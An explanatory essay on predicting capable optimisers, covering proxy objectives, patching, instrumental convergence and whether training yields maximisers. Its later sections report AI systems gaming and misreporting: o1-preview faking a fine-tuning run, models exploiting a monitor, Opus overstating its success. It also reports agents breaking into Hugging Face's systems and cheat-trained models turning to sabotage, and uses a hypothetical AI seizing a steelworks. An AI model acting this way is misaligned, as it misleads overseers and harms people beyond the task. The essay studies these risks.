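A simpler game shows how this can happen. It lasts ten turns, and on each turn the player chooses between a safe move and one that loses at once. You can't tell which is which, so you give each a 50% chance of being safe. Deep Blue can tell and always plays the safe move. RandomBlue in effect tosses a coin, so it has a 1 in 1,024 chance of surviving all ten turns.

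If neither player stopped early, you would also give any particular sequence of ten choices the same probability for both, 1 in 1,024. Your forecasts of the result differ because you expect Deep Blue to choose the safe move, whichever it is, but see no connection between RandomBlue's move and the safe one.

In chess, the rules and the position determine which moves are safe, so someone with unlimited computing power could work them out. In the ten-turn game, such an observer would give the safe move a probability of 100%, and RandomBlue would then play exactly like Deep Blue. Real observers can't do this because they are not logically omniscient, meaning they can't compute all the consequences of what they know. According to Arbital, the two forecasts can differ only for this reason. That is right for chess, but hidden information can have the same effect. If a friend knows which of two doors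 is locked and you don't, no amount of calculation will tell you which one your friend will try.

An observer can sometimes predict how well an optimiser will score on a fixed function without knowing what it will choose. Suppose f gives a score of 1 for the smaller prime factor of a particular twenty-digit number and 0 for anything else. A laptop can find the factor in about a second. An observer without a computer might have millions of candidates, and a program that picked one of them at random would almost always score 0, but the observer can still be confident that the laptop will score 1.

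### What a surprising move reveals

Suppose a player has to choose between an ordinary move and an odd one. A grandmaster will finish the game in either case, so only this choice matters. You know that the ordinary move wins 60% of the time. You think there is a 20% chance that the odd move has a clever idea behind it and wins 70% of the time, and an 80% chance that it has none and wins 20% of the time, so you estimate that it wins 30% of the time on average.

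A reliable maximiser, which always makes the move with the better chance of winning, will play the odd move only if that move contains the idea. Seeing it play the odd move should therefore raise your rating of the move from 30% to 70%. RandomBlue plays the odd move 20% of the time whether or not the idea is there, so seeing it do so should leave your rating at 30%.

Before either player moves, you expect the maximiser to win 62% of the time and RandomBlue to win 54%. The odd move raises your forecast to 70% for the maximiser and lowers it to 30% for RandomBlue. Arbital describes the same contrast without numbers, saying that a surprising move is bad news for the opponent if Deep Blue makes it and good news if RandomBlue does.

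Most players fall somewhere between perfectly reliable and random. The table shows how your rating of the odd move should depend on how often the player picks the better move in positions like this one.

| Chance that the player picks the better move | Your rating of the odd move after seeing it |
|---|---|
| 100% | 70% |
| 99% | 68% |
| 95% | 61% |
| 90% | 55% |
| 80% | 45% |
| 50% | 30% |

Even if the player is right nine times out of ten, you should still think the ordinary move was better. In 100 such positions, the player would on average make 18 odd moves that contained the idea and 8 that were blunders. The blunders are common enough to bring the average below 60%.

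*Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, an online supplement to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, similarly argues that if a move by former world chess champion Magnus Carlsen looks bad to you, you should look for what you missed. But if your opponent is only moderately better than you, some of their apparent blunders will be real. Your trust in a move should depend on how reliable the player is in that kind of position, which a high rating does not always guarantee, as KataGo's losses showed.

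The inference also depends on how accurately you have rated the ordinary move. Suppose you are sure that the odd move wins 30% of the time. You think there is an 80% chance that the ordinary move wins 70% of the time, and a 20% chance that it has a flaw and wins only 20% of the time. A reliable maximiser will play the odd move only if the ordinary one has the flaw. Seeing the odd move should therefore lower your forecast of the player's chance of winning from 62% to 30%, even if you trust the player completely. In chess, a player who gives up a queen may have seen a win, or may have seen that the queen was lost anyway.

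Arbital acknowledges both possibilities but expects the surprising move to be unusually good, because it had to be better than every alternative. This is convincing when the alternatives look good for separate reasons, since you would have to be wrong about all of them, but less so when a single threat you overlooked could ruin them all.

We can also learn about the world from a capable agent's choices. In *Vingean Agency* (Demski, 2022), Bob knows that Alice wants cheese and believes that she knows everything he knows, and possibly more. When she turns left, he can conclude that there is probably cheese on the left. A reader of the post pointed out that even a very intelligent agent may lack evidence that the observer has. If Bob moved the cheese while Alice was away, he can infer from her turn only where she thinks it is.

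### The lower bound

Bob also expects Alice's actions to be at least as effective as the best plan he can think of. If S is the set of strategies an observer knows and t is the one the agent will choose, then

E[f(t)] ≥ max E[f(s)] over all s in S,

where the expectations are the observer's. In the first chess example, the best strategy you know is to play the ordinary move, which wins 60% of the time. You expect the maximiser to win 62% of the time because it will play the odd move when that is better. The lower bound is the matching claim turned into a forecast, so the same conditions apply.

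The lower bound on the optimiser's expected performance rises as the observer learns better strategies. A dispatcher whose best route is 405 km long should expect a good optimiser to find one at least that short. If a colleague then finds a 398 km route, the dispatcher should lower that limit to 398 km. But the dispatcher still can't tell from known routes how much shorter the optimiser's could be. An observer could have expected AlphaEvolve's result for the kissing number in 11 dimensions to fall between the old record of 592 and the proven limit of 868, but couldn't have worked out that it would be 593.

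A forecast that AlphaEvolve would at least match the best known result would have been right for about 95% of the problems in Google DeepMind's announcement. However, the researchers chose the problems and sometimes gave the system hints.

### Ruling strategies out

By the same reasoning, an efficient agent probably won't choose strategy X if strategy Y looks better for its goal, unless Y has a flaw or X has a merit that we have missed.

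These exceptions can be common. In both chess examples, the ordinary move looks twice as good as the odd one, but a perfectly reliable maximiser still plays the odd move 20% of the time. Arbital recommends usually just saying that the agent would not do X, to avoid giving unlikely exceptions too much weight. That wording is sensible when Y is clearly better, but too confident when the observer's ratings are as uncertain as in these examples.

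When the scores are exact, neither exception can occur. If three dispatchers have measured routes of 412, 398 and 405 km, an optimiser that at least matches them will not choose the 412 or 405 km route. It may not choose the 398 km route either, because there may be a shorter one that none of them has considered. Writers on AI risk often use this rule to reject claims about what a superintelligence would do.

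The agent must also be able to carry out Y. If the 398 km route crosses a bridge that is too weak for the van, the shorter route is no reason to expect the system to avoid the 405 km route.

### Measuring a result in bits

The lower bound compares an agent's result with the strategies an observer knows. *Measuring Optimization Power* (Yudkowsky, 2008) compares the result with all possible outcomes. You rank the outcomes by the agent's preferences, find the share that are at least as good as the one it achieved, and calculate

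optimisation in bits = −log₂(share).

A result in the top 1 in 1,024 counts as 10 bits, and each extra bit halves the share of possible results that are at least as good. Of the thirty-two five-symbol strings, two have the highest score, so finding one of them counts as 4 bits. Ten strings score at least 3, so a score of 3 counts as about 1.7 bits. Deep Blue's survival in the ten-turn game counts as 10 bits compared with tossing coins.

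The measure also quantifies the gap between predicting a score and predicting a string. If you are sure that a system will output a 500-bit string ranked in the top 1 in 2^100, you are predicting a result of at least 100 bits, but a 121-digit number of strings (2^400) qualify.

Counting outcomes assumes they would all be equally likely without the agent. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) instead uses a default distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome if the agent does nothing or takes some standard action. The number of bits depends on this baseline. For example, a route scores 10 bits if only 1 in 1,024 random routes is at least as good. If the baseline is the routes experienced dispatchers would choose, and one in four dispatchers would do at least as well, the same route scores only 2 bits.

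A reader of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* argued that choosing the baseline is the whole problem. Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, so a sensible baseline has to depend on the agent's surroundings. But to choose such a baseline, we already have to know what makes one task harder than another, which is much of what we wanted to learn from the measure.

The number of bits can also grow without the task becoming harder. If the strings in the earlier example had 500 symbols instead of five, only the two that alternate between 0 and 1 would still have the highest score. Finding one of them would count as 499 bits instead of 4, although the pattern would be just as easy to spot.

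The measure also doesn't reflect how much better one outcome is than another. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* considers correcting this by measuring every outcome's value relative to the worst one. But adding a disaster to the list of outcomes could then bring an agent's score close to zero, even if the disaster had no chance of happening.

Yudkowsky also treats a result worth many bits as evidence that an optimiser was at work, because such a result would be very surprising otherwise. A reader objected that the evidence also depends on what an optimiser would have achieved. Chance produces a result worth at least 10 bits only once in 1,024 tries, but if any optimiser would have reached at least 100 bits, a result worth 10 bits shows that no optimiser produced it.

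### Predictions without knowing the final goal

Arbital argues that we can sometimes be more certain of an agent's methods than of its goals. If people found a well-designed alien machine with superconducting cables, they could guess that the cables carried electricity efficiently without knowing what the electricity was for. This is an example of instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals often have reasons to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as acquiring energy.

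Suppose a system is trying to maximise a function you know nothing about. If it can calculate scores exactly and keeps the best string it has found, another hour of computing time cannot lower its score and might raise it, so you can predict that it will accept the hour if offered.

This prediction assumes that the extra hour has no drawback, that the system can choose whether to accept it, and that the system takes its future searches into account. The researchers decided how long to run AlphaEvolve, so it did not make such choices. The system must also have something left to gain. In the five-symbol example, more computing time is useless once the system has found an alternating string and knows that no string scores higher.

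Predictions about acquiring energy or money need similar assumptions. The agent must expect the benefits of having the resource to outweigh the drawbacks of getting it, including any resistance from others. A resource that would help with most imaginable goals may still not help much with the goals an actual system has. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises the possibility that instrumental convergence holds only weakly or doesn't apply to the goals advanced AI is likely to have. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* questions arguments that treat power as an instrumentally convergent goal.

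### How far the comparison with markets goes

The prices of heavily traded shares are the usual example of estimates whose errors outsiders cannot predict. *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence* illustrates this with the example of an uncle who buys Nintendo shares because he likes Super Mario. The sellers also know about the game. If investors had overlooked it, the first fund to notice would buy shares until the price rose and the opportunity disappeared.

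Some people do beat the market. The same supplement mentions friends of the writers who made money by anticipating how COVID lockdowns would affect share prices. Arbital recommends being suspicious of a simple strategy that seems to earn steady profits, because it may carry a small risk of losing all of them.

The comparison with markets gives little reason to think that outsiders can't predict an AI system's errors. Markets correct their errors because traders can profit from them, and an AI system may have no similar way of correcting its own. For example, KataGo's misjudgement of rings of its own stones went unnoticed until researchers trained a program to exploit it.

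The comparison is even less useful for instrumental efficiency, because markets set prices rather than choose strategies. A company could in principle set up a market for each of several reactor designs, with bets that counted only if it built that design. The prices might show which design traders thought was best, but someone would still have to invent a good design before traders could bet on it. According to Arbital, most companies don't use such markets even to choose among known options. If companies were instrumentally efficient, a customer could get the best reactor design anyone could imagine just by writing a contract that paid for it.

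### When the goal or the agent's strength is uncertain

Greater capability makes a forecast more accurate only if the observer is right about the agent's goal. If Deep Blue's programmers had reversed its goal, it would have used the same computing power to lose. An observer who didn't know about the change would have confidently predicted a win and been wrong almost every time. A weak program with the same reversed goal would be worse at losing, so the observer's forecast would fail less often.

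In its first searches, AlphaEvolve maximised the evaluator's approximation of an integral rather than the integral itself. Anyone who thought it was maximising the true integral would have wrongly expected a useful function.

People who try to infer an unknown goal from an agent's past results can easily find a goal where there is none. After thirty coin tosses produce an irregular sequence, for example, anyone can claim that a hidden agent wanted exactly that sequence, which would make the result worth 30 bits. *Measuring Optimization Power* avoids this by requiring a theory about an agent to improve predictions enough to outweigh its extra complexity. The invented goal fails this test because it does not help to predict further tosses.

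Observers also need to know how strong the agent is relative to the task. One way to measure a chess player's strength is by how many pieces the player can give up at the start and still win. *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence* notes that Carlsen could probably start without a rook and still beat anyone who was not a chess master. That gives most people good reason to trust his moves more than their own analysis. But the supplement does not extend this to Stockfish's analysis, which could find moves that Carlsen had missed.

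An observer who understands the agent well enough doesn't need this kind of reasoning. *Vingean Agency* gives the example of ants in a kitchen. Someone who knows how ants find food could predict their behaviour from that mechanism, but it is usually easier to assume that they will find the food somehow.

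## What do these expectations add to arguments about dangerous objectives?

Many writers on AI risk start with a harmless-sounding objective and ask what a very capable system would do to achieve it. The matching claim affects what we should expect once the objective is settled, but has no bearing on which objective a system will have. These writers use the claim to reject reassuring stories about what a system would do, to explain why an objective with good familiar solutions can still be dangerous, and to argue that forbidding bad solutions one at a time will not help.

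### Reassuring stories

Imagine an AI whose only goal is to have as many paperclips as possible, which the literature calls a paperclip maximiser. Someone might say that it would be a good neighbour, because it could buy steel and electricity from people. The standard reply has five steps:

1. The system chooses the plan that it expects to produce the most paperclips.
2. Trading with people would produce a certain number of paperclips.
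3. A person can describe another plan, such as seizing the steelworks, that the system could carry out and that would apparently produce more.
4. The system can find that plan too, or one that is at least as good.
5. The system will therefore probably not settle for trade.

This argument uses the rule for ruling strategies out, so it has the same exceptions. It also doesn't show that the system will seize the steelworks, or even that it will do anything harmful. If trade scores 60, seizing the steelworks scores 80 and some harmless invention scores 100, the system will choose the invention. But the person who told the story can no longer rely on it unless they show that some harmless plan scores higher than every harmful plan the system could find. That is much harder than describing one harmless plan that scores well.

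The same reasoning counts against implausible stories of disaster. In the film *Avengers: Age of Ultron*, an AI instructed to promote world peace decides to exterminate all life by lifting a city with rockets and dropping it like a meteor. *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence* points out that if much of the audience can think of a better way to do this, a dangerously intelligent AI could too. In December 2024, Yudkowsky and Soares asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for more effective methods, and its list included "Engineer a targeted virus". This answer is weak evidence about what any AI could achieve, because naming a plan is far easier than making it work. But it shows that a system can notice obvious faults in a plan long before it could carry out a better one.

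In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares apply similar reasoning to the hope that a superintelligence would naturally feel wonder and joy. They write that these qualities "are not maximally useful" (quoted in Huntington's 2026 review of the book in *Family Medicine*). They think an AI could keep such qualities if its makers carefully built it to care about them, but that this would take deliberate work because other ways of thinking are more efficient. This is a good reply to anyone who expects intelligence alone to produce a sense of wonder, but it leaves open how hard the deliberate work would be.

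According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), the book argues that it is easy to predict that people will, by default, lose control of superhuman AI. This is like predicting that Kasparov will win a chess game without predicting his moves. A review in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, objects that the book's conclusion depends on three unsettled questions: how hard it is to align an AI with human wishes, whether a misaligned AI would defeat humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman AI. The matching claim bears mainly on the second question, since it is a reason not to count on outplanning the AI. It doesn't settle that question, because people might have information or resources that the AI lacks.

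### The unforeseen maximum

Designers often can't write down exactly what they want, so they give a system a proxy objective, a function to maximise in its place. Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum* describes how this can go wrong. If U is the proxy and V measures how good a result is by the designers' own standards, the argument is:

1. The designers consider the plans they can think of and find that π₁ has the highest expected U.
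2. They see that π₁ is also good by V, so they build a system to maximise U.
3. The system searches a larger set of plans, which includes an attainable plan π₀ with E[U | π₀] > E[U | π₁] but a much lower V.
4. The system picks the plan with the highest expected U that it can find.
5. It therefore rejects π₁, and may pick π₀ or something equally bad.

In a 2009 talk, for example, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that an AI should maximise its gains in compressing its observations, meaning how much shorter its description of them becomes as it learns. He expected this to motivate science and art, because a scientific law lets one describe many observations briefly. Yudkowsky replied that the AI could instead build a device that encrypts a very regular stream of 1s and 0s and later reveals the key.

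To see why this would score so well, suppose the device encrypts a million 1s. Without the key, the output looks random and takes about a million bits to record. Once the device gives the AI the key, a few thousand bits might be enough to record the key, the encryption method and the fact that the original was all 1s. The AI has gained more than 990,000 bits of compression without discovering anything about the universe, and it can repeat this with a new key.

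The argument depends heavily on how many more plans the optimiser considers than a person does. Suppose there are a million possible plans, and ten of them score highly only because of a flaw in the proxy. A person who inspects 100 plans at random has about a 0.1% chance of finding one of the ten, while a full search finds them all. The table shows the chance for searches between these two sizes.

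| Plans examined | Chance of meeting at least one flawed plan |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 10% |
| 100,000 | 65% |
| 1,000,000 | 100% |

If the flawed plans score between 91 and 100 and no other plan scores above 80, the full search will always output a flawed plan, even though flawed plans make up only 0.001% of the possibilities.

Tests on a weaker system may not reveal the problem either. If an early version examines 1,000 plans, there is a 99% chance that it finds no flawed plan, so the proxy appears safe. The designers might then give the system more computing power because the tests went well. Arbital calls this kind of failure a context disaster, in which a system behaves well during development only because its options are limited.

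Arbital's *Missing the weird alternative* suggests that people may do worse than random inspection, because they tend to search for plans they would like. Someone trying to open a stuck jar doesn't consider dynamite, for example. People may also notice that π₁ raises U and stop there, without asking whether anything else would raise it more. Arbital acknowledges that chess players pose a difficulty for this psychological account, since they can look for moves that would be bad for them and good for their opponents. Designers who deliberately look for flaws could therefore do much better than the table suggests, especially if they know where proxies usually fail.

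The argument also only works if the system can find and carry out the flawed plan. *Most Functions Have Undesirable Global Extrema*, an online essay, gives the example of an AI that maximises the probability that a particular glass is full of water, and suggests that the highest-scoring plans might include taking over the galaxy and building a giant structure to protect the glass. A reader objected that finding the maximum of a function can be very hard. The essay's author accepted this and gave a better version of the argument, in which the danger comes from any high-scoring bad outcome that the AI can feasibly bring about, even if it is not near the maximum. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (2022) similarly treats optimising a proxy as a search that tends towards higher scores but need not reach even a local optimum.

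The same reader pointed out that filling the glass achieves the goal of a full glass. If every plan that fills the glass scores exactly 1, taking over the galaxy has no advantage over using a tap. It would score higher only if the score kept rising with small improvements, such as raising the chance that the glass stays full from 99.9% to 99.99%. If the proxy is exactly what the designers want, no high-scoring plan is flawed. For example, a valid arrangement of 593 spheres improves on one of 592, however strange it looks. But AlphaEvolve could exploit an evaluator that only approximated an integral.

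### Patching

An obvious response to a flawed plan is to forbid it. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* argues that this often leads to a very similar plan:

1. The system's highest-scoring plan, X, is bad, so the designers forbid X or subtract points for it.
2. Another plan, X′, scores highly for the same reason as X but falls just outside the ban.
3. X′ still scores higher than any good plan.
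4. The system can find X′.
5. It therefore chooses X′ or another plan that scores at least as high.

In the example with ten flawed plans, forbidding the one that scores 100 makes the system choose the one that scores 99. The designers would have to forbid all ten before the system chose the honest plan. If the system could later search ten million plans, and flaws were equally common among the new ones, there would be another ninety flawed plans.

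Arbital tells a longer story about an AI that maximises human happiness. At first it tells jokes and takes out people's rubbish. As it becomes more capable, it starts planning to give people heroin, so the programmers add a 100-point penalty for doing so. It then plans to give them cocaine, then to invent a drug that is not on the programmers' list, then to pay humans to administer heroin. The programmers block each of these plans, and another to advertise heroin, and the AI goes back to taking out the rubbish and seems safe. It then becomes too capable for the programmers to edit, and discovers that it could alter people's brains to produce their own opiates.

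Arbital's story assumes, for the sake of argument, that the programmers catch every bad plan before the AI carries it out, and that the AI lets them change its goal until the last step. The story is therefore only about whether patches would work under favourable conditions.

Arbital also gives three conditions that must hold together for patching to be expected to fail. The system must be searching for anything that meets its criterion, the domain must be too complicated for people to list all the similar plans, and the designers must lack an exact definition of what they value. All three hold for a system that searches for ways to increase human happiness. Tic-tac-toe doesn't meet the second condition, because someone who forbids the centre square can check that no other square has the same strategic role. Chess is complicated enough to meet the second condition but doesn't meet the third,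 because its rules define checkmate exactly, so programmers don't need endless patches to specify what counts as winning.

Similarly, after a government bans a profitable practice, companies often adopt one that differs just enough to be legal. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* cites Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that designed fleets for a naval wargame. The "patches" were changes to the game's rules, and Eurisko several times found new strategies close to the old ones.

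A repair is more likely to last if it removes the cause. If all ten flawed plans exploit the same programming error, correcting that error removes all ten. The AlphaEvolve researchers did something like this when they restricted the search to step functions, whose integrals they could calculate exactly. The patching argument is therefore much stronger against banning particular outputs than against a change made by designers who understand why those outputs scored well.

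The system might also learn the general rule from examples. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* discusses whether an AI could see enough human restrictions to infer unlisted ones, such as "Don't imprison small children", without simply learning to manipulate the person who sets them. Google DeepMind (2020) described a simple case of such manipulation. A simulated robot trained on people's judgements to grasp an object instead learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it appeared to be grasping it. Replacing a list of rules with a judge gives the system a new proxy, which may also be flawed.

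*Steering RL Training* tested patches on a language model that was learning to write code and could cheat. A monitor flagged answers that seemed to be cheating, and the researchers either lowered the scores of those answers or left them out of training. Lowering scores reduced cheating more than leaving answers out did, but it also did more damage to the model's coding when the monitor was less accurate. In some runs, the model learned to exploit flaws in the monitor. So patches can help a good deal even when they don't remove the problem, and the heroin story is better as a warning than as a forecast of what every patch will do.

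Christiano had another reason to doubt that the story was much of a forecast. In a comment on Arbital's page, he agreed that a system which maximises X with some penalties added "looks totally doomed", but thought reasonable people would therefore not build one. On this view, the argument is a reason to reject one kind of design, and little about AI in general follows from it. Yudkowsky replied that their real disagreement might be about whether advanced systems will end up taking the maximum of anything over a large set of options. He thought they would, including the systems Christiano favoured, which would choose actions according to a person's approval.

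### How capable the system has to be

A system that was efficient relative to all of humanity could find every better plan that people can see. Christiano objected that few concerns about AI require that much. He added that the safety problem does not seem to change in kind when a system becomes smarter than people in every way, and that the main change is how hard it is for people to do anything useful. He was willing to start from the much weaker assumption that the system is epistemically efficient relative to an average college graduate.

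The three arguments support him on this. To defeat a reassuring story, the system only has to find the better plan that a person has already found. Finding an unforeseen maximum requires a wide search, but not necessarily an intelligent one. In the table above, a program that picks plans at random has a 65% chance of finding a flaw within 100,000 attempts. To get around a patch, a system only has to find a slight variation on a plan it already had.

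Yudkowsky accepted that the concept of efficiency often assumes too much, but still thought it was useful, partly because it gives a short reply to people who say that an AI will do something to achieve a goal when another plan would achieve it better. He also wanted to distinguish superintelligence from companies, which people sometimes describe as superintelligent even though they make obvious mistakes. Christiano thought the comparison with companies was helpful, because many solutions to aligning AI would also apply to organisations.

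The difference matters more for defences than for the dangers. If a system is superhuman in only some respects, people may be able to use its weaknesses to detect or stop a bad plan. But if it is efficient relative to everyone, a defence can't rely on it missing something that people can see.

### Whether training produces a maximiser

All three arguments assume that the system chooses plans by their score on some function. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, an early paper on the subject, made this explicit by considering future systems with a utility function that assigns value to states of the world. It set aside the reinforcement learning agents of the time, which learned from rewards. But companies now use reinforcement learning to train language models. A training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, in ways that tend to raise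 its score. The algorithm searches for high scores, but the finished model may not.

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI researcher Alex Turner argued that reward shapes a model without necessarily becoming its goal. In a basic form of reinforcement learning, the model takes an action a, receives a reward R, and the algorithm changes the parameters θ by

α × R × ∇ log π(a),

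where π(a) is the probability the model gave to that action, ∇ log π(a) is the direction of change that would make the action more likely, and α is a small number that sets the size of the change. The reward determines how strongly the algorithm reinforces the action. Nothing in the formula requires the model to know about the reward or to want more of it.

As a simplified example, suppose a model solves programming tasks honestly 99% of the time and cheats 1%. Honest attempts earn a reward of 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, while cheating always earns 1. Suppose also that each round of training multiplies each method's share by its average reward, then rescales the shares to add up to 100%. The odds of cheating double every round, so after ten rounds the model cheats 91% of the time. The model could just have acquired a habit of cheating, though an observer might conclude that it wants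 reward. If it had never cheated at the start, the rate of cheating would have stayed at zero, however high the reward for it.

Critics reply that Turner's argument covers only a narrow and largely outdated class of methods, and that today's language models do pursue reward, citing the models' attempts to game their scores. A model that understands how people will grade it could plan for a high grade, and the formula doesn't prevent training from producing such a model. But gaming alone doesn't show that a model pursues reward, because the model in the example would also game its score out of habit.

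Turner's argument also doesn't make trained systems safe. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves deny that training reliably gives an AI the goal its makers intended. If a model ends up pursuing some other function g, the three arguments apply to g instead of the reward, but are harder to use because nobody can search for plans that score highly on a function nobody has written down. If the model has only a collection of habits, the arguments may not apply, although the habits could still be harmful.

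### The argument from exploitation

Some writers argue that any sufficiently capable agent will behave like a maximiser, however people train it. Suppose an agent prefers an apple to a carrot, a carrot to a banana and a banana to an apple. It starts with an apple and pays a penny to swap it for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to get the apple back, so it has lost three pennies and gained nothing. Theorems show that an agent whose preferences satisfy four conditions, including a ban on such cycles, acts as if it were maximising expected utility, which is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by how likely the agent thinks they are. If violating any of these conditions lets others exploit an agent, and a capable AI would avoid exploitation, then it should act like a maximiser.

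Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, rejects every part of this argument. One of the four conditions, continuity, has no known exploitation argument to support it. An agent that violates it might pay a penny to avoid a one-in-a-million risk and the same penny to avoid a one-in-a-trillion risk, which may seem unwise but doesn't guarantee a loss.

Bales also doubts that a capable AI would avoid all possible exploitation. Company boards face strong competition, yet many decide by majority vote, which can produce the same cycles. If three directors rank three options, from best to worst, as XYZ, YZX and ZXY, a majority prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. The companies survive, presumably because few people can exploit the cycle or because voting has other benefits. Removing every inconsistency from an AI would take computation and effort that its makers might put to better use, since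 people could still cheat a perfectly consistent agent by lying to it.

Finally, Bales points out that every behaviour maximises some utility function. The agent that lost three pennies might value a banana most at one o'clock, a carrot at two and an apple at three. More simply, we can assign a positive utility to whatever the agent does and zero to everything else. So even if we knew that an AI would maximise expected utility, we could not predict anything from this without knowing more about the function.

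The matching claim avoids this problem because it specifies f before the system acts. A claim that a system will maximise paperclips also avoids it, so watching the system could refute that claim. But "a superintelligence will maximise something" is too weak to support any of the three arguments. Bales thinks a more modest version holds, in which the pressure to make AI competent pushes it towards behaving like a maximiser, especially in situations that it often meets and where exploitation is a serious risk. He suggests combining this with evidence about an AI's likely goals, which may matter more than whether its choices fit the formula.

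### Uneven abilities

A person who has found a better plan can't always assume that a very capable system will find it too. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that AI is likely to remain "strange", superhuman at some tasks, subhuman at others, and prone to surprising errors even where it is mostly brilliant. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in various environments. They think no single scale can rank people and machines, because there are so many possible goals and environments and no neutral way to weigh them.

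Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect people to keep some advantages for as long as human minds work differently from AI. If they are right, a system's success on other problems is weak evidence that it will find a particular plan. KataGo, for example, was superhuman at Go but missed moves that amateurs could find. Yudkowsky's reply to Christiano suggests instead that enough cognitive power would eventually close such gaps. There is little direct evidence for either view about systems far more capable than today's.

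However, strangeness does not make a system less dangerous. Chilson and Schwitzgebel warn that one bizarre failure doesn't prove that a system lacks general intelligence, just as optical illusions don't prove that people lack it. They discuss images that an image-recognition program mislabels after researchers make changes too small for people to see. Experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues in 2019 indicated that the program was responding consistently to patterns in the data that people can't see. A search for images that such a program labels as smiling faces could therefore produce pictures in which nobody would see a face. A system that thinks differently from us may miss plans that are obvious to us, but it is also more likely to find high-scoring plans that we would never have checked.

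### Language models that game their scores

Researchers have documented many cases of reward hacking, in which language models raise their scores in ways their developers did not want. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* describes a test by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The task was to speed up a program that fine-tunes (further trains) a language model, without changing what the program did. After several failed attempts, OpenAI's o1-preview made the program copy an already fine-tuned model and add small random changes to its parameters, so that the program appeared to have done the training.

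This is an unforeseen maximum on a small scale, since copying is much faster than training. It is less clear that o1-preview was maximising its score from the beginning, because it tried legitimate methods first. Nearly all of the article's examples come from models with extensive reinforcement learning, and the article suggests that such training rewards the traits that lead to hacking. This explanation fits both Turner's account and his critics'.

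*Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026) argues that "hacking" is the wrong word, because the model is doing an excellent job of finding the maximum of the function people gave it. The fault often does lie in the function, but a model can successfully exploit a flaw in it and still score well below the maximum. Its success shows only that exploiting the flaw scored better than what the model would otherwise have done.

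The function may not even determine what kind of model the training produces. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on programming tasks that Anthropic had used to train production models. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in other situations, for example by cooperating with malicious users and attempting sabotage. The programming score did not reward this wider misbehaviour. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared.

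The reward was the same with either instruction, so looking for high-scoring plans would not have revealed the difference. The experiment supports Turner's view that the effect of reward on a model depends on more than the reward itself. It doesn't show how often models would discover such cheats unaided, because the researchers supplied them.

By 2026, cheating had become common enough to make some measurements of ability hard to interpret. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR did not consider these figures robust, but the more than twentyfold difference suggests that Sol cheated on many of the tasks that determined the result. Anyone asking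 whether Sol could match a skilled person on those tasks first has to decide whether the function to be maximised is the automatic score or the work that the score is meant to measure.

Some AI agents have also cheated by acting outside their assigned task. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, apparently to learn how the test would score them.

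Researchers still disagree about whether models do such things because they want a high score. In a discussion of *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, one participant describes trying to stop Anthropic's Opus from making its work look more successful than it was. Opus readily agreed that its users disliked this, but it was almost impossible to make it stop. The participant concludes that Opus was obeying an overpowering urge, since a model that wanted to satisfy its user, or even to fool a careless judge into thinking the user was satisfied, would have stopped. Another participant replies that models do adapt to what they believe the grader wants, and that the evidence is clearest for OpenAI's models.

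One way to test whether a model is trying to maximise its grade or following a habit is to give copies of it different information about what the grader rewards. A model trying to maximise its grade should change its behaviour to suit the grader, even when the grader rewards something unusual, while a model following a habit should behave much the same as before. The answer could differ between companies, or between tasks for the same model, and a model could have both the habit and the goal.

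## How can people vouch for a system whose choices they cannot foresee?

Tests can show how a model behaves only in the situations people think to test. To trust it in other situations, people need a reason that covers outputs they have not seen. Deep Blue's programmers had such a reason because they knew how it searched through possible continuations of a game. Arbital's *Vingean reflection* explains that this knowledge gave them good grounds to believe that Deep Blue was trying to win and reasoning effectively about how to do so.

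### Approving a design without a list of its actions

Vingean reflection is this kind of reasoning about an agent whose exact outputs you can't predict. The agent may be a program you are designing, a successor that a program is designing, or your own later self. Instead of approving a list of actions, the designer approves a general statement:

∀a (the system outputs a → C(a)).

In words, for every action a, if the system outputs a, then a meets condition C.

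Suppose a delivery firm wants a program that never sends its van over a weak bridge. The program can search for routes by any method, but its last step deletes every route that crosses the bridge. If no routes remain, it outputs "stay at the depot". Anyone who reads the last step can prove that no output crosses the bridge, even though nobody knows which route the program will choose.

Most useful conditions are harder to check. *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, contrasts two military systems. Engineers could use existing methods to verify that a drone obeys certain rules of engagement. Verifying an artificial general that runs a whole war would be a different problem, because a general has far more freedom and more chances to find unexpected strategies.

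An agent also needs Vingean reflection to decide whether to keep thinking. A chess program that could reason about itself would not spend another minute on a move if it expected its further thoughts to aim at losing. But it can't know in advance what those thoughts will be, because if it did, it would not need the extra minute.

### Löb's theorem and the trusting successor

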